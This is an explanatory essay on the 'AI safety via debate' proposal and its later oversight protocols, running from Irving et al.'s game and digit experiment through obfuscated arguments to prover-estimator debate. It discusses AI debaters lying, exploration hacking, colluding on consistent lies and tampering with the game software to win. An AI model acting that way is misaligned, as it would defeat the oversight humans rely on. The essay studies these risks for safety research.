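Opposing sides can also end up arguing in writing without having agreed to do so. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report on greenhouse gases by five researchers known for disputing mainstream climate science. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked them himself. They argued, among other things, that warming would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for many of its emissions limits.

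The department invited public comments, and more than 85 climate scientists organised a joint reply within about five weeks. It was over 400 pages long, roughly three times the length of the report, and went through the claims chapter by chapter. The scientists accused the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies they had cited. Readers could check both accounts against those studies.

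The exchange answered the objection about sources, but the critics still needed far more people and pages than the original authors. A written gallop is slower than a spoken one, and few policymakers will read 400 pages to find out who was right. The scientists could at least divide the work among specialists, while a lone debater has to know every subject.

No judge was assigned to decide between the two documents. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published their own review in September 2025 and concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had grown stronger since 2009. Environmental groups had sued over how the department set up its panel, and Wright dissolved the panel that month, before it issued a revised report. In February 2026 the agency withdrew the 2009 finding anyway, mainly on the legal ground that Congress had never given it the power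 to regulate these emissions.

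## The debate game proposed for supervising AI

The climate scientists who answered the Energy Department's report went through it chapter by chapter, because readers might have believed any claim they didn't address. In the game that three OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, a critic has to refute only one claim, and the judge can ignore the rest. This saves the judge a lot of work if the critic picks the right claim.

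### The rules

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version of the game in five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's gain is the other side's loss (game theorists call this zero-sum), so each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

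The judge might be told to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". Both debaters are normally copies of one model, which improves through self-play, playing against itself and learning from the results. The program AlphaZero mastered the board game Go this way. The model starts as a beginner against another beginner, and its opponent improves at the same rate as it does.

People couldn't judge enough debates to train the debaters, so a reward model trained on human verdicts judges most of the debates. The reward model can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, as the proposal assumes.

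The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where this is true, a lying debater will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, so training should push both copies towards honest answers. Irving and his co-authors treat whether the claim is true as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

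"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer to that, the second wins. The first would also lose by switching to Hawaii at this point, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

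Nobody in this exchange lists all the advantages of both places. Every statement allows several replies, and each reply allows several more, so the possible debates form an enormous tree. The right answer depends on the whole tree, but a single debate follows only one path through it. That path is still evidence about the rest, because a strong debater would have taken a better branch if there had been one. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate their moves but can count the final score, and the winner is probably the better player.

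The inference fails if the loser played badly. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent raised all the relevant criticisms. A reader also pointed out in an online discussion of Irving and colleagues' proposal that the vacation debate is unrealistic for strong players. A debater who foresaw the reply about expedited passports wouldn't have raised the passport problem. If honesty is the best strategy, two strong debaters will often give the same answer and have nothing to argue about.

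### What a limited judge can check

The mathematical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. Theorists treat such methods as feasible. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time and ask which questions it can settle with different kinds of help.

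| Help for the judge | Questions the judge can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | P: questions the judge can answer alone | Is this number prime? |
| One adviser, whom the judge doesn't trust | NP: questions where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check | Can these exams fit into ten time slots without a clash for any student? |
| Two ideal debaters, with more rounds for longer questions | PSPACE: questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Who wins this Go position if both sides play perfectly and the number of turns is limited? |

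Finding a workable exam timetable can be very hard, but a judge can easily check one that an adviser supplies. The adviser has no simple way to prove that no timetable works. A debate can handle harder questions because the critic searches for the counterexample. In a game, for example, the proposer offers a move and claims that it wins against every reply, and the critic must find a reply that beats it.

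Counting prime numbers shows how debate can reduce a long calculation to one small check. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose a dishonest proposer claims there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. These parts add up to the false total, so at least one of them must be wrong, and the critic challenges the second. The proposer then has to split that range, and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The critic challenges the 12–15 count, and the proposer claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. When the critic challenges 14–15, the proposer has to name the prime and chooses 15. The critic challenges that too, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5.

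The critic had to choose only four times (8–15, 12–15, 14–15 and finally 15) because each choice halves the range. For all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, about 10³⁰ in total, 100 choices would be enough. The judge only has to add and to test one number. If the proposer is honest, the critic never finds a false part to choose.

Complexity theorists had studied similar games well before 2018. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor wrote about "debate systems" in 1995, and *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) belongs to the same tradition. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake, so Irving and his co-authors present it only as an analogy. The halving method also fails for random processes, because a dishonest proposer could choose the random events so that each step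 looks plausible but the final result is almost impossible. Later researchers have designed protocols for debaters with limited computing power, and the newest, by Li and colleagues, has guarantees that hold even in the worst case.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask in *Debate is efficient with your time* how much of a debate the judge has to look at. They measure this in bits, or single yes-or-no values, and define a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that suffices.

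The main method is a form of cross-examination. The proposer writes down the result of every step in a calculation, which may take millions of entries. The critic writes down only the number of one step that it claims is wrong. The judge reads that number, then looks up the step's claimed result and the two values that went into it. In a calculation with a million elementary steps, identifying a step takes 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The result and the two inputs are one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits in total. For a trillion steps, the total would be 43 bits.

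The debaters can also take over the judge's reasoning. The proposer writes out, step by step, how the judge would reach a verdict after reading the whole debate, and the critic points to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for any question that a debate of reasonable length can settle, the judge needs to read only a small number of bits, which grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

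They give a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. But that is the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of the input, and their upper limit can be higher. If the judge's checking procedure took a million cubed (10^18) steps, the limit would be 63 bits, still a tiny fraction of the input.

These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The judge in the proof also only has to apply a simple logical rule to a few bits, which is much easier than deciding whether a document supports a statement, as a human judge may have to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could read so little in debates between real language models.

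### The digit experiment

In 2018, AI systems were too weak to debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image-recognition program, saw only the pixels they revealed. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total, and the judge then decided which digit fitted those pixels better. The players could choose pixels to mislead the judge but couldn't alter them.

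| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy with random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest player's wins when the liar can change its story | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Honest player's wins when the liar must name a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

In the last version, the honest player won an image only by beating all nine possible lies about it, so these figures come from a strict test. Making the liar commit to a digit mattered a great deal, because otherwise it could adapt its lie to the pixels already revealed.

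The liar's remaining successes mostly involved passing off other digits as an 8 or a 9, for instance a 5 as an 8. The honest player could have settled the matter by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink, but the rules let players reveal only pixels from the written stroke. Such evidence of absence would also settle the case of the missing schools.

The experiment showed that an opponent can help a weak judge in a very simple game. The players chose their moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test training. Because the comparison was with randomly chosen pixels, we can't tell how the judge would have done if a single adviser had chosen all of them.

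The team also built a website where people could play a similar game in words, arguing over whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel. An honest player might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the liar might answer that it is a blade of grass. The honest player could reply that grass would also be green above or below that spot, and they would continue until they disagreed about a single pixel. The honest player usually won in informal games, but the team ran no formal experiment.

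### Checking one school instead of twenty

The same kind of narrowing could work on the school programme. Suppose the proposer says that the programme raised test scores by 5 points, and breaks this down into four sub-claims:

- The programme pupils averaged 205.
- The pupils outside the programme averaged 200.
- The sample is complete, meaning that the programme average covers all twenty schools.
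- The two groups of pupils were similar before the programme began.

The critic, who has access to the same data, says the sample is incomplete because School 14 is missing. The proposer can concede and lose, or insist that the average includes School 14's 25 pupils. In the second case, the judge opens the file of School 14 scores used in the average, finds it empty, and does not open the other nineteen files.

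A speaker on stage could reply that School 14 dropped out in the first week. In this game, a proposer who gives that reply abandons the claim that the sample is complete, and so loses. A proposer with a good reason for leaving out two schools would do better to give it at the start. The debate could then be about whether that reason is true, and the judge would hear about the omission either way.

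Finding the empty file refutes the proposer's argument, but it doesn't prove that the programme had no effect. If School 14's pupils averaged 155, adding them alone would lower the programme average only to about 202.4. A critic whose own answer was "no gain" would have to defend it by claiming, for example, that the scores of all 500 programme pupils add up to 100,000. The original proposer could then challenge that total. The halving method from the prime number example would narrow the dispute to a single school after at most five choices.

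Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal is impossible to fake. They also point out that two debaters can't usefully argue over a coin flip if nobody shows the coin.

### Five premises

The argument for AI debate depends on five premises:

1. The debaters have opposed incentives, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.
2. Debaters can split a claim into sub-claims, at least one of which is false if the claim is false.
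3. The critic can find the false sub-claim.
4. The judge decides the small question that remains correctly.
5. Training actually leads the debaters to play honestly.

If all five hold, the trained system should give the best answer available to it, even when the judge could not have worked it out. The system can still be wrong when the answer depends on information that neither copy of the model has.

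The zero-sum reward is meant to give the debaters opposed incentives. Irving and colleagues reject the alternative of rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because nobody can define honesty in advance and the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. The zero-sum rule could fail if a debater broke into the software that runs the game and arranged for both sides to win every time.

Mathematical proofs are a good case for splitting. Suppose a debater says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake in a huge proof. The opponent answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they reach one inference that the judge can check, perhaps without knowing what all the words mean. Because the debater named the *first* mistake, they can't switch to a different one if this attack fails.

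Conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence are harder to split into points that can be debated separately, because refuting one piece proves little. Debaters could state how confident they are in each piece, so that a critic could attack only the ones where the proposer was overconfident. A reader of the proposal objected that even a proposer who is well calibrated overall will be too confident about some points, and a critic could study half of the points twice as hard and attack the worst one. The same reader worried that short debates would disadvantage answers whose merits take long to explain. For example, when debaters compare two programs, it is easier to argue for speed than for good design.

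A critic that is a copy of the proposer should be good at finding the proposer's deliberate lies. But the proposer might run a long calculation before the debate and lie about the result, and the critic wouldn't have time to check it. Irving and his co-authors suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which should make intentional lies easy to detect, though not necessarily easy to refute. This access still wouldn't rule out obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither copy can find with reasonable effort.

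The judge has to be good enough to settle the small questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate may amplify a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. It could help a judge who changes their mind when someone points out a bias reach better conclusions than they would alone, but make a judge who enjoys having a bias confirmed even more biased. Debate might then work only if judges are above some threshold of ability, and nobody knows whether people are above it.

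Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that people can reliably judge an AI's arguments. Commenting on *Why I'm excited about Debate* (Ngo, 2021), he compared human approval to an early search engine that ranked pages by how often they contained the word "omelet". This found recipes well enough until spammers filled their pages with the word. Similarly, people can recognise good arguments of the kind people make, but a system that searches hard enough for whatever wins approval will find arguments that sound good and are wrong.

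Ngo largely agreed, but hoped that debate would let people evaluate more complex arguments before it failed, leaving enough time to develop something better. Another commenter suggested having people judge each step separately, as in a mathematical proof, which can be long without any step being difficult. That would protect the judge only if the claim can be split into steps that simple.

A debate can be harmful even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who make only accurate statements can still choose them to influence how the judge interprets the evidence.

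Training could fail even if honest play is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. Training could also fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a critic might never try a certain argument, to keep people from learning about it.

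*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate to make a system safe. The developer would need evidence against exploration hacking, a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and reliable human input. The paper covers only settings where a few mistakes can't do much damage, and says that nobody can yet make a strong case. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning. The PSPACE theorem is about perfect players, but developers have to work with the players that training produces.

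### What changes when the debaters are copies of one model

Some objections to human debate are weaker when the debaters are two copies of the same model. Peter Miller may have won the Rootclaim debate partly because he knew the evidence better than his opponent, but the two copies start with the same knowledge and verbal skill. One author of the proposal doubted that this was a large advantage, because a model may argue one side of a question better than the other. Speaking order may also matter, but researchers can measure its effect and have the debaters swap places.

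The rules also weaken the Gish gallop. Tournament debaters lose credit if they leave an opponent's argument unanswered, but in this game refuting one argument is enough to win, so a debater who makes 21 claims gives the opponent 21 targets. This works only if the judge follows the rule. Irving and his co-authors worry that a judge who sees a weak point refuted may still believe a more emotional one.

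The debate game has no public audience, so it doesn't risk giving a fringe view a platform or making experts look evenly divided. The AI systems can choose their answers and even agree, while students at a tournament must defend the side they drew. But a system that changes its mind halfway through still loses, as a human debater would.

The design does much less to help the judge, who may know little about the subject but must still reach a verdict when the debate ends. It also rewards models for being convincing, which seems like training them to deceive. Irving and colleagues admit this is uncomfortable, but reply that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to fool whoever scores it.

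### The poor record of human counterparts

*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* cites human public discussion as a counterexample to the idea that debate rewards the truth, because simple false ideas often beat complicated true ones. A false claim may take one sentence to state but a short textbook to refute, and the dishonest side can find something to attack on every page.

The post then considers a more hopeful comparison, with a competitive market. Sellers who charge too much lose customers, much as debaters who argue badly lose debates. But if buyers always expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they get, competition will supply far more lollipops than are good for them. Similarly, skilled debaters would compete to say whatever a biased judge finds persuasive, and better debaters would make this worse.

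A commenter replied that long arguments deserve some suspicion because each additional step might be wrong. That is true on average, but the post is about cases where the longer argument is right. A better answer is that public discussion, unlike the debate game, has no rule for narrowing a dispute. In a debate, the honest side can point out one false consequence of the simple claim and make the opponent defend it, instead of presenting the whole textbook. It is still unclear whether the judge would recognise that consequence as false, so the comparison with biased buyers is the harder one to answer.

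A reader of the proposal by Irving and colleagues asked why companies don't already choose between two suppliers by having them debate. One reply was that each supplier can safely exaggerate because it knows things about its own products that its rival can't check. Copies of a model that work from the same information have fewer such secrets. Geoffrey Irving, the proposal's lead author, added that people use adversarial debate quite often, but under rules written by interested parties, such as lawyers in the courts, so he thought it reasonable to expect better designs.

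Courts have long tried to protect juries from misleading arguments. *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* describes a US federal rule that lets a court exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The post suggests that a mediator could screen AI debates in the same way before the judge sees them. Such rules suggest that an opponent's replies cannot always undo the effect of misleading evidence.

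Human debaters also learn to exploit the rules. Some competitive debaters respond to time limits by speaking very fast. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* asks whether models given a length limit would similarly develop a compressed language that people don't naturally use.

### Hobbhahn's objections and Shah's replies

The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn raised several of these worries in *The limits of AI safety via debate*. He imagined a traveller from 2022 debating an equally well-informed opponent and trying to convince a judge in 1800 that he had played the video game Fortnite that day. The judge would have to accept electricity, computers and the internet, and might be unable to understand them at all. He also thought that judges might be biased or badly motivated, that a simple false explanation might beat a complicated true one, and that a clever debater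 could deceive the judge.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the judge doesn't need to understand Fortnite. The full justification might be a tree with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ branches, but the debate would follow only one path. If the opponent denied that electricity exists, the dispute might come down to whether two balloons repel each other slightly after someone rubs them on hair, which a person in 1800 could judge.

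Hobbhahn objected that the traveller has several things to prove, while the opponent needs to defeat only one. Shah answered that the opponent gets only one attempt, so it has to attack the weakest sub-claim. If that attack fails and it tries another, it loses. The judge never learns why the other sub-claims are true, but the opponent's decision not to attack them is some evidence that they are. This evidence is only as reliable as the opponent's choice of which sub-claim to attack. The listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's television example makes the same inference.

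Shah said that a company using debate to check its own AI has good reason to want honest verdicts, unlike a television audience that wants its side to win. He accepted that debate would fail if the judge, like a dog, lacked some minimum ability, however good the debaters were.

Hobbhahn and Shah disagreed longest about deception. Hobbhahn imagined that current physics is fundamentally wrong and that both debaters know it. The honest debater has to explain an unfamiliar theory, while the dishonest one can defend what the judge already believes. Shah agreed that deception would work in a short debate of this kind. But he persuaded Hobbhahn that the honest debater could point out where the accepted theory fails before presenting the new one.

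Hobbhahn updated his post to say that most of his criticisms were wrong or weaker than he had thought. He now saw only one real problem for debate with well-intentioned judges, and it would arise wherever a lie is harder to refute than to tell.

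## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Obfuscated arguments are the extreme case of the lies that still worried Hobbhahn. The critic knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step in the argument.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) illustrates this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to factor it with an ordinary computer. Suppose a dishonest proposer says that it is prime. The smaller factor would have to lie below the number's square root, so the proposer divides the range up to the square root into two parts and claims that neither contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these sub-claims is false, but neither knows which. In the earlier game about counting primes, the critic knew which half to challenge because it could do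 the counting itself. Here it would have to factor the number, so it can only guess, and the proposer can divide the range again after every guess.

### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano came across such arguments while testing debate with people in all the roles. The questions were physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. To make sure the judges knew less than the debaters, they accepted only judges who passed a short critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

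Barnes and Christiano changed the rules of debate to stop some familiar tricks used by dishonest debaters. Some debaters were evasive, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims and sent one disputed claim to the next round. Others made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The rules therefore let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made, which doesn't know how the debate continued. Because people can't be copied, a teammate who had read only that far could answer for a human debater.

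If a statement has a 98% chance of being true, a liar who puts it at 99.99% will look more accurate than an honest debater who says 98%, 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore also changed the scoring, to measure how well debaters' probabilities fitted the outcomes rather than how often they won. Wilf had similarly complained that the Rootclaim judges rewarded extreme numbers.

None of this stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. Their general recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater chooses a statement A that neither side can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims both that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it is the second, and if A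 is false, it is only the first, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, using a new statement that neither side can settle. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false, and each looks 99.9% certain.

When neither side can find the flaw in an argument, the critic can only say that there must be one somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge has no easy way to tell the two situations apart. Honest arguments about the physics problems were also long, and one error could ruin them. In one case, about thirty statements made up less than half of the honest argument. The debaters' largest disagreement about any of the final statements was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement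 to favour the honest side.

A reader suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the argument looks obfuscated. This would probably work in the RSA example, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that it would always help. An experienced physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have turned out messy before, and a debate gives the judge little way to check such experience.

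Barnes and Christiano had not systematically shown the arguments from these debates to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws, so we can't tell from these examples how often a capable critic would fail. The examples do show that the problem can arise in ordinary language as well as in cryptography.

### What limited computing power does to the original guarantee

A critic with the unlimited computing power that the 2018 theorem assumes would factor RSA-2048 and challenge the half that contains the flaw. Nobody expected real debaters to be that powerful, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that models would have shortcuts and could explain them to the judge one piece at a time.

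They came to see this hope as too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions they could have fully verified with that much work. Theorists call this class of conclusions MA. It is roughly what a single untrusted adviser can prove to a judge who makes random checks, so adding a second debater helps much less than the theorem seemed to show.

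Barnes and Christiano think this problem matters in practice because experts often know things for reasons they can't spell out. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A model that has learned its own concepts from data would have the same difficulty.

They saw two kinds of large argument that a judge could still trust. Some are short enough that random checks would probably find even a single flaw. Others are robust, meaning their conclusions would be wrong only if they contained many flaws. Most later protocols either build on one of these possibilities or require the proposer to write everything out.

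### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires the proposer to write out every step of its reasoning in a form that people could check. As in the cross-examination described earlier, the critic then names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A proposer that claims RSA-2048 is prime can no longer rely on splitting the claim into two vague halves. It would have to either list every possible factor it had ruled out, which would take far too long, or give a shorter proof with a mistake in one of the written steps.

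"Doubly-efficient" means that the debaters and the judge both need to do only limited work. If solving a problem takes T steps, an honest debater can solve it and win the debate in time proportional to T log T, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

People's judgements differ, so one version of the protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and is told to leave out studies with clearly flawed methods. Suppose the proposer leaves out a study and estimates that three out of four people would call it clearly flawed. If the critic objects, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

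In this version, the number of raters needed also depends on how sensitive the result is to small changes in the judgements, because small changes in many judgements can add up to a large change in the result. If shifting every judgement's probability by one percentage point can shift the result's probability by K points, the number of raters needed grows with K². Even if K were 1, settling one disputed step would take millions of ratings with the constants in the proof.

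The main drawback is the length of the written argument. A programmer using this protocol would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can check may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own calculation is short. The protocol therefore helps when the full argument is tedious to check, but not when the system can't write it out.

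A scientific paper with all its data and code, followed by a comment that identifies one error, works in much the same way. But here the critic's job is to read everything, which a referee with two hours to spare can't do.

### Estimating where a mistake might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments that the debaters write out only in part. Their protocol, first released in 2025, no longer asks the critic to find the mistake. The critic only has to give reasonable probabilities, and the proposer has to show that they are wrong:

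1. The proposer answers the question, and the critic estimates the probability that each possible answer is right.
2. The proposer says whether the critic's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. The rules then draw answers from these probabilities and work out what they imply for the claim. If they contradict the critic's earlier estimate in the direction the proposer predicted, the proposer gains and the critic loses.
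4. The proposer chooses a sub-claim for the next round. In the last round, human judgement replaces the critic's probabilities.

For example, the critic might first give a claim a 30% chance of being true, then give the sub-claims probabilities that imply 80%. A proposer who said 30% was too low would gain, on average, 0.5 times the stakes for that round.

Now suppose a dishonest proposer offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The critic says that exactly one is false and gives each a 10% chance of being false. The proposer has no good way to attack these estimates. If it picks a true sub-claim, the critic's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and if it obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. An honest proposer can wait for a dishonest critic to contradict itself or human judgement. The stakes rise every round,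 so what the honest proposer gains then outweighs anything it lost earlier.

The guarantee for honest proposers requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument whose conclusion needs all ten sub-claims has a ρ of 10. The obfuscating proposer exploited the fact that such a conclusion can be certain to be wrong even when each sub-claim has only a 10% chance of being wrong.

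An honest proposer who knows the right answer but has only unstable arguments for it will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones, and they consider it safer to reject both. The protocol stops the dishonest debaters in the physics examples, but it probably also rejects the honest arguments there that one error could ruin.

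The critic also needs extra computation to produce its probabilities. The theorem limits the critic's work to a multiple of the proposer's, but the multiple contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q sub-claims. With ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion, so the number of sub-claims in each round has to stay small. The proof constructs a good critic using a learning procedure that nobody could run in practice, because it requires the right answers in advance. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces one.

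The original version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it for the 2026 version. They and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

In this newer protocol from Li and colleagues, the proposer splits a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. The critic can either show that the conclusion depends too delicately on the sub-claims, in which case the proposer loses at once, or pick one sub-claim at random for the proposer to split in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judge checks the last sub-claim.

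Their example is a claim that people would accept if most of the published papers on a subject were correct and supported it. Suppose the proposer lists two thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers meet them, so at least one sixth of all the papers are wrongly listed. Checking one listed paper at random therefore exposes a lie with a probability of at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. Sixteen independent checks would all fail to find one at most about 1% of the time.

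If the proposer says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single lie is enough to create a false majority. The critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The right to object stops a dishonest proposer from always choosing an argument like this. The same calculation for other majorities among 99 papers shows how quickly checking gets harder as the margin shrinks:

| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | ρ |
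|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives the same measure of stability as before, which for these majorities is one divided by the chance of finding a lie. In other arguments, some sub-claims matter more than others, so the critic should check those more often. It can calculate how often from the rule that connects the sub-claims to the conclusion. This calculation gives a quantity that complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity. The critic doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so the method works even when the proposer has hidden the flaw.

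After d rounds of splitting a false claim, a random path ends at a false statement with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/64, so running 147 debates would catch a false claim at least 90% of the time. Checking everything would require checking qᵈ statements, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. With q = 99 and three rounds, that is 970,299 statements.

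The newer protocol's guarantees are also stronger than those for prover-estimator debate. Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. For each dishonest proposer, some critic will keep the proposer's rewards low, but the right critic may depend on that proposer in complicated ways. During training, the critic would have to adapt every time the proposer changed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer. In the newer protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning that each side does best by following the rules honestly whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Their guarantee also holds for each question, while the earlier one held only on average and allowed wrong answers to a small fraction of questions.

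They also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to use human judgement is to ask about one statement at a time. Even a checker who sees the whole argument and has an honest critic's help needs a number of judgements proportional to ρᵈ. In the example with ρ = 4 and three rounds, reaching the right answer 90% of the time takes at least 52 judgements. With fewer, changing some small set of statements could reverse the conclusion, and the checker would probably not notice because those statements get so little attention. The count includes the critic's predictions of what people would say, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't avoid this limit. Its judge checks one step, but its critic has to go through all of them.

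Getting below ρᵈ would require more knowledge of how human judgement works, or a critic who can exploit the proposer's limitations. Li and colleagues leave both possibilities open, though they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, as the classical proofs would require.

### Whether stable arguments need an opponent

The critic in this last protocol only calculates how often to check each sub-claim and then draws one at random, which a simple program could do. The protocol therefore barely relies on the usual argument for debate, that an opponent with a motive to win will find what others miss.

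*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater. Its method applies to calculations that call on human judgement many times but whose results stay the same if a small fraction of those judgements are wrong. A single untrusted AI system can then prove its result to a judge who checks only a sample. In the version with the smallest sample, the sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of judgements that can be wrong without changing the result. This version assumes that a cheating system has limited computing power.

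Chen and colleagues think this kind of robustness is natural when people supply the judgements, since a result that depends on every judgement being right wouldn't mean much. Where it is missing, they suggest rephrasing the question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That should help with careless mistakes but not with mistakes that most people share.

Their method doesn't cover everything that the protocol of Li and colleagues does, because it requires a complete description of the calculation at the start, while debaters in that protocol can invent sub-claims as they go. It also fails when the result depends on every judgement, since the judge would have to check them all. A critic who reads the complete written argument and points to the mistake is still very useful then, so the theory most clearly supports using a critic when the result depends on every judgement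 but the argument is short enough to write out.

### Knowledge that the debaters have to learn

All of these protocols treat the AI system's advantage as computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions this. No computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of such problems efficiently, so an AI system that seems to do so has probably learned something about the cases that come up in the real world. The paper therefore models debaters who start knowing neither the right answers nor which arguments the judge will accept. They debate one question after another and learn only from the verdicts, without seeing the true answers.

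Rewarding the critic for winning works poorly in this model. Every critic loses to a proposer with the right answer and an irrefutable argument. If developers judge critics by their worst-case losses, all critics therefore look equally good, including one that always concedes. In one small example, a proposer starts by guessing both an answer and an argument, and one time in four both guesses are wrong. If the critic concedes, this pair wins, and the proposer repeats it forever. Regret, a better measure, counts only the losses the critic could have avoided. A critic trained on regret always challenges the proposer, which then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it settles on the right answer.

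Even with the better measure, opposition can be a disadvantage. In another example, opposed debaters get half the questions wrong in the worst case, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. However, the cooperating debaters in the model share the aim of finding the truth. Without that aim, they might agree on a lie, as Irving and colleagues feared, so the example doesn't offer a way to avoid the disadvantage.

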